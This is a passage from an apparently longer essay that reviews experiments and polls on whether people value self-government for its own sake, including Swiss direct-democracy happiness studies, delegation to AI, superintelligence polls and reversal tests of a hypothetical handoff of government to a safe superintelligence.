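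*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too rarely to both, even after being told that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The paper suggests that much apparent distrust of algorithms is a general wish to keep control of decisions. Some participants may also have doubted that the AI was better. Freundt's method avoids this problem, because the delegate can't do better or worse than the participant.

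### Swiss voters and their foreign neighbours

Laboratory decisions are small and private, so evidence about real voting would be more useful. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (1999), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared Switzerland's 26 cantons, which differ in how easily citizens can propose a law or force a referendum. They found that people in cantons with more direct democracy were happier. This could be because referendums lead to policies that people like better, or because people value having a say.

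Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, separated the benefit of voting on policies from the benefit of the policies themselves by comparing citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them. If only the policies mattered, stronger direct democracy should make both groups happier by the same amount. They used more than 6,000 interviews from the early 1990s, in which people rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 8.2 out of ten.

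Citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners in Swiss cantons with weak direct democracy, and 0.80 points more satisfied in cantons with strong direct democracy. Frey and Stutzer attribute the 0.25-point difference to the value of having a say. After allowing for income, health and other influences, they estimate that about two thirds of the benefit of direct democracy comes from the right to take part and one third from better policies. They also estimate that having the strongest participation rights in Switzerland instead of the weakest would make a citizen 9.1 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied with life, compared with 6.5 percentage points for having a high income instead of a low one.

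People seemed to benefit from having the rights rather than from using them. Citizens were no more satisfied in cantons with higher turnout or in cantons that held more votes. This makes some sense, since people can value a right, such as the right to complain, even if they never use it.

The gap between citizens and foreigners could have other explanations. Voters might choose policies that suit themselves, so foreigners would get less out of direct democracy even if nobody cared about having a say. Frey and Stutzer assume that this effect is small, because the national government sets most of the rules that treat foreigners differently. Cultural differences between language groups could also look like effects of voting, because direct democracy tends to be strongest in German-speaking cantons and weakest in French- and Italian-speaking ones. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*,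 Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) examined newer data and found no reliable link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they allowed for language. Frey and Stutzer had also allowed for language, so the results don't differ because one study left it out.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, add a statistical objection. The survey's thousands of respondents lived in only 26 cantons, and methods that don't fully account for this tend to exaggerate the effects of cantonal institutions. Using a 2006 survey and a method designed for such data, they found no substantial effect of direct democracy on happiness. They found some evidence that people were more satisfied with how democracy worked where citizens used their rights more often, which is nearly the opposite of Frey and Stutzer's finding that having the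 rights mattered but using them did not.

The later studies make it doubtful that there is any effect on happiness. Even if the original figure is correct, it compares stronger voting rights with weaker ones, and Swiss citizens could elect their governments in every canton. The foreigners are a closer match for people under an AI government, because they had no vote. They were at most 0.8 points less satisfied than citizens, and part of that gap must come from other things, such as being far from their families. But many had chosen to move to Switzerland and could return to a country where they could vote, which nobody could do after a worldwide handoff to AI.

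Life satisfaction is also an awkward measure of intrinsic value. If the right to vote makes people happier, voting is a means to happiness, and a superintelligence might find other ways to make them just as happy. Someone who thinks self-government is good apart from all its results could still think so if citizens were no happier than foreigners.

### Letting machines decide

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray attributed this to a belief that moral decisions require a mind that can both reason and feel, and that machines lack such a mind. People objected less when the machine only advised a human.

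Later studies of government found a similar pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. Participants considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human officials. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that people are more comfortable with AI helping to place refugees or match unemployed people with work than with AI deciding who gets parole.

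In most of this research, people judged decisions that somebody else would make. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, instead asked 5,639 people either to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin supplements for seven, or to pass the decision on. The decision was hypothetical for some participants and real for others, for whom the researchers paid out one donation in ten. Some could pass the decision to another participant and others to an AI, and they knew nothing about how either would decide.

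In a group of mostly students, 17 per cent passed the decision to the AI, while fewer than 7 per cent passed it to a person. In larger German and American samples the figures were 28 and 18 per cent. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, people were more willing to use the AI but less willing to use another person. They also rated the AI's moral ability more highly when it could relieve them of a real decision. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to be rid of the responsibility.

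Bigman and Gray's participants wanted humans to make moral decisions, but many of Hüholt and Szech's participants didn't want to make such decisions themselves. The same person could easily hold both attitudes. If officials feel this way, they might hand difficult decisions to AI faster than the public would like, and sincerely believe that the AI was better at making them.

More than 70 per cent still kept the donation decision. This is weaker evidence of a wish for control than the experiments on decision rights, because they gave up nothing to keep it. Many may simply have had a view about which charity was better. The students who delegated gave mostly practical reasons. About 44 per cent of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, whereas hardly anyone said this about another participant.

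### Polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. About 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

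This is strong support for waiting, but most of it could be about safety. People who want proof of safety first may not object to superintelligence once they have the proof. Those who answered "never" may think people should always govern themselves, or may just think nobody could prove superintelligence safe. The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. A person might want a controllable AI because an uncontrollable one could kill them, or because they don't want to be ruled.

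For *European Tech Insights 2021*, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries, including China and the United States, about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI that had access to people's data and would serve their interests. About 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed. These answers don't fit well with the idea that nearly everyone values human government for its own sake. But they don't show that half of Europe wants government by AI, because people would still have held the remaining seats, and some respondents were probably expressing their opinion of politicians. The survey also took place before most people had used a capable chatbot.

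*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared ways of regulating AI and tended to prefer public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international cooperation to national control. They may have wanted a say in how AI develops, or expected companies to cut corners.

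To find out whether people value control for its own sake, a pollster would have to describe an AI that was certain to be safe and would govern better than people do. The pollster could then ask whether respondents would still want people to govern, and for how long, if waiting meant some of their relatives would die of diseases the AI could have cured. Many respondents wouldn't believe this description of the AI, so their answers would still partly reflect fear. Freundt's lottery experiment suggests that a pollster should also let people say they would prefer not to decide.

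### Reversing the length of the period

People might favour more years of human government only because human government is what they have. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed two tests for this status quo bias, using intelligence as their main example. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer with drugs or gene therapy, and they would certainly think it bad to make everyone less clever. People who reject both changes should explain what is so good about the present average, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best one. If they can't, they probably prefer it because they are used to it.

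Suppose someone thinks that people should govern themselves for another 200 years before handing over to a safe superintelligence. The reversal test has three steps:

1. Ask whether it would be worse to hand over now.
2. Ask whether it would be worse to wait 400 years.
3. If the answer to both is yes, ask why 200 years is better than either.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to reject a change in either direction. A family may refuse both a bigger and a smaller house because moving is expensive. Here, though, people bear the burden of changing governments whenever the handoff happens, so that burden is a poor reason to delay it. Risk isn't a good reason either, because the superintelligence is equally safe at every date. The person needs a reason such as a value that levels off over time, or a goal that people would reach after about two centuries.

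Nobody is used to a 200-year wait, however, so someone who fails this test may just have picked a round number. A past case is a better test for status quo bias. Suppose a safe superintelligence had been available in 1826. Anyone who is glad that people went on governing themselves must think self-government was worth two world wars and smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Anyone who would rather have had the superintelligence in 1826 has to explain why it would be better to wait now. They might say that humanity had more left to achieve then, since most countries had not yet abolished slavery and nobody had published the theory of evolution. But judgments of this case may be biased in another way, because nobody alive today would have been born if history had changed so much in 1826, and people tend to be glad of whatever led to their own existence.

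The double reversal test adds a story in which keeping things as they are requires action. In Bostrom and Ord's version, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, so people use gene therapy to raise their intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become cleverer than before unless they undo the therapy. Hardly anyone would say they should undo it. But then it seems that higher intelligence was good all along, and that people should have wanted the therapy even without the chemical.

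A similar story can test whether the length of the human-governed period matters. Suppose people plan to hand over government to a superintelligence in 200 years, but a shortage of a rare metal will delay building it by another 200. To keep to their plan, they develop a manufacturing process that saves 200 years. Miners then discover plenty of the metal, so with the new process people could build the superintelligence at once. Should they destroy the process so that they still have to wait 200 years?

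Someone who really thinks a 200-year wait is best should agree to destroy the process. Many people would probably refuse, because destroying it would condemn billions to die of diseases that the superintelligence could cure. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, these people never had good grounds for preferring the wait, because they accepted it as the normal course of events but rejected it when they had to bring it about.

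Another explanation for their refusal is that destroying the process looks like doing harm, while waiting as planned looks more like letting harm happen, which many people think is less bad. They could therefore refuse to destroy the process and still think the original plan was reasonable. We can partly check this by reversing the story. Suppose a discovery would make the superintelligence available now, so people impose a ban that adds 200 years and keeps the handoff on its original date. The discovery then turns out to be a mistake, and the ban now means waiting 400 years. A person who wants exactly 200 years should lift the ban. Most people would find this much easier than destroying the process, because lifting a ban does no obvious harm. But if they lifted it, they would have shortened the period in one story and declined to lengthen it in the other, which suggests that on balance they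 want the cures sooner.

This wouldn't show that they place no value on self-government, because they could think that two centuries of it would be good in itself but that the cures were worth more. The tests are useful against someone who says that waiting is better overall but can't say why.

### Whether people prefer reality or what they are used to

Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into his experience machine because they care about reality. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the case to students, 84 per cent refused. But plugging in means leaving the only life they know, so people who refuse may be objecting to that change rather than to the illusion.

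The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine being told that they had, by mistake, spent their whole life so far in an experience machine. They could stay in the machine and forget being told, or leave it for their real life. Some students learned nothing about that life, while others learned that they were really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison or a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco.

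| What the students learned about real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Prisoner | 87% |
| Millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality above all, most should have chosen to leave the machine in every version. The millionaire version is the most revealing, because life outside was real and apparently more enjoyable, yet half the students would have stayed. De Brigard concludes that people's answers to Nozick may show a preference for the status quo more than a preference for reality. His samples were small and the choice was imaginary, but these results make it risky to infer much from people's refusal of Nozick's experience machine. The same caution applies to Nozick's result machine, which would carry out people's decisions for them.

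A similar experiment about government would ask people to imagine that they had grown up under a wise AI government that everybody knew about. They could keep it, or vote to govern themselves for 200 years and then bring it back. If hardly anyone voted for self-government, a wish to keep human government today would look like attachment to the familiar. If many people voted for it, even if it meant fewer cures for disease, that would be stronger evidence that people value self-government itself than any current poll provides.

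Even if the attachment is only to the familiar, it need not be a bias. De Brigard's students may have stayed in the machine because they loved the people they knew there, and it would be odd to attribute love for one's friends solely to status quo bias. Cohen would say the students were right to give extra weight to a valuable thing that already exists.

One way to tell the difference is to see how people react when they learn how their preference began. Suppose an employee has kept the same pension plan for years and learns that the company assigned it to him by lottery. If he had no other reason for keeping it, he will probably be happy to switch. A student who learns that her university chose her room-mate by lottery won't be any more willing to change room-mates, because the two have become friends. Many people would react like the employee if they learned that an AI could take over the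 tax office. They might react more like the student if it were to replace a town council on which they and their neighbours had served.
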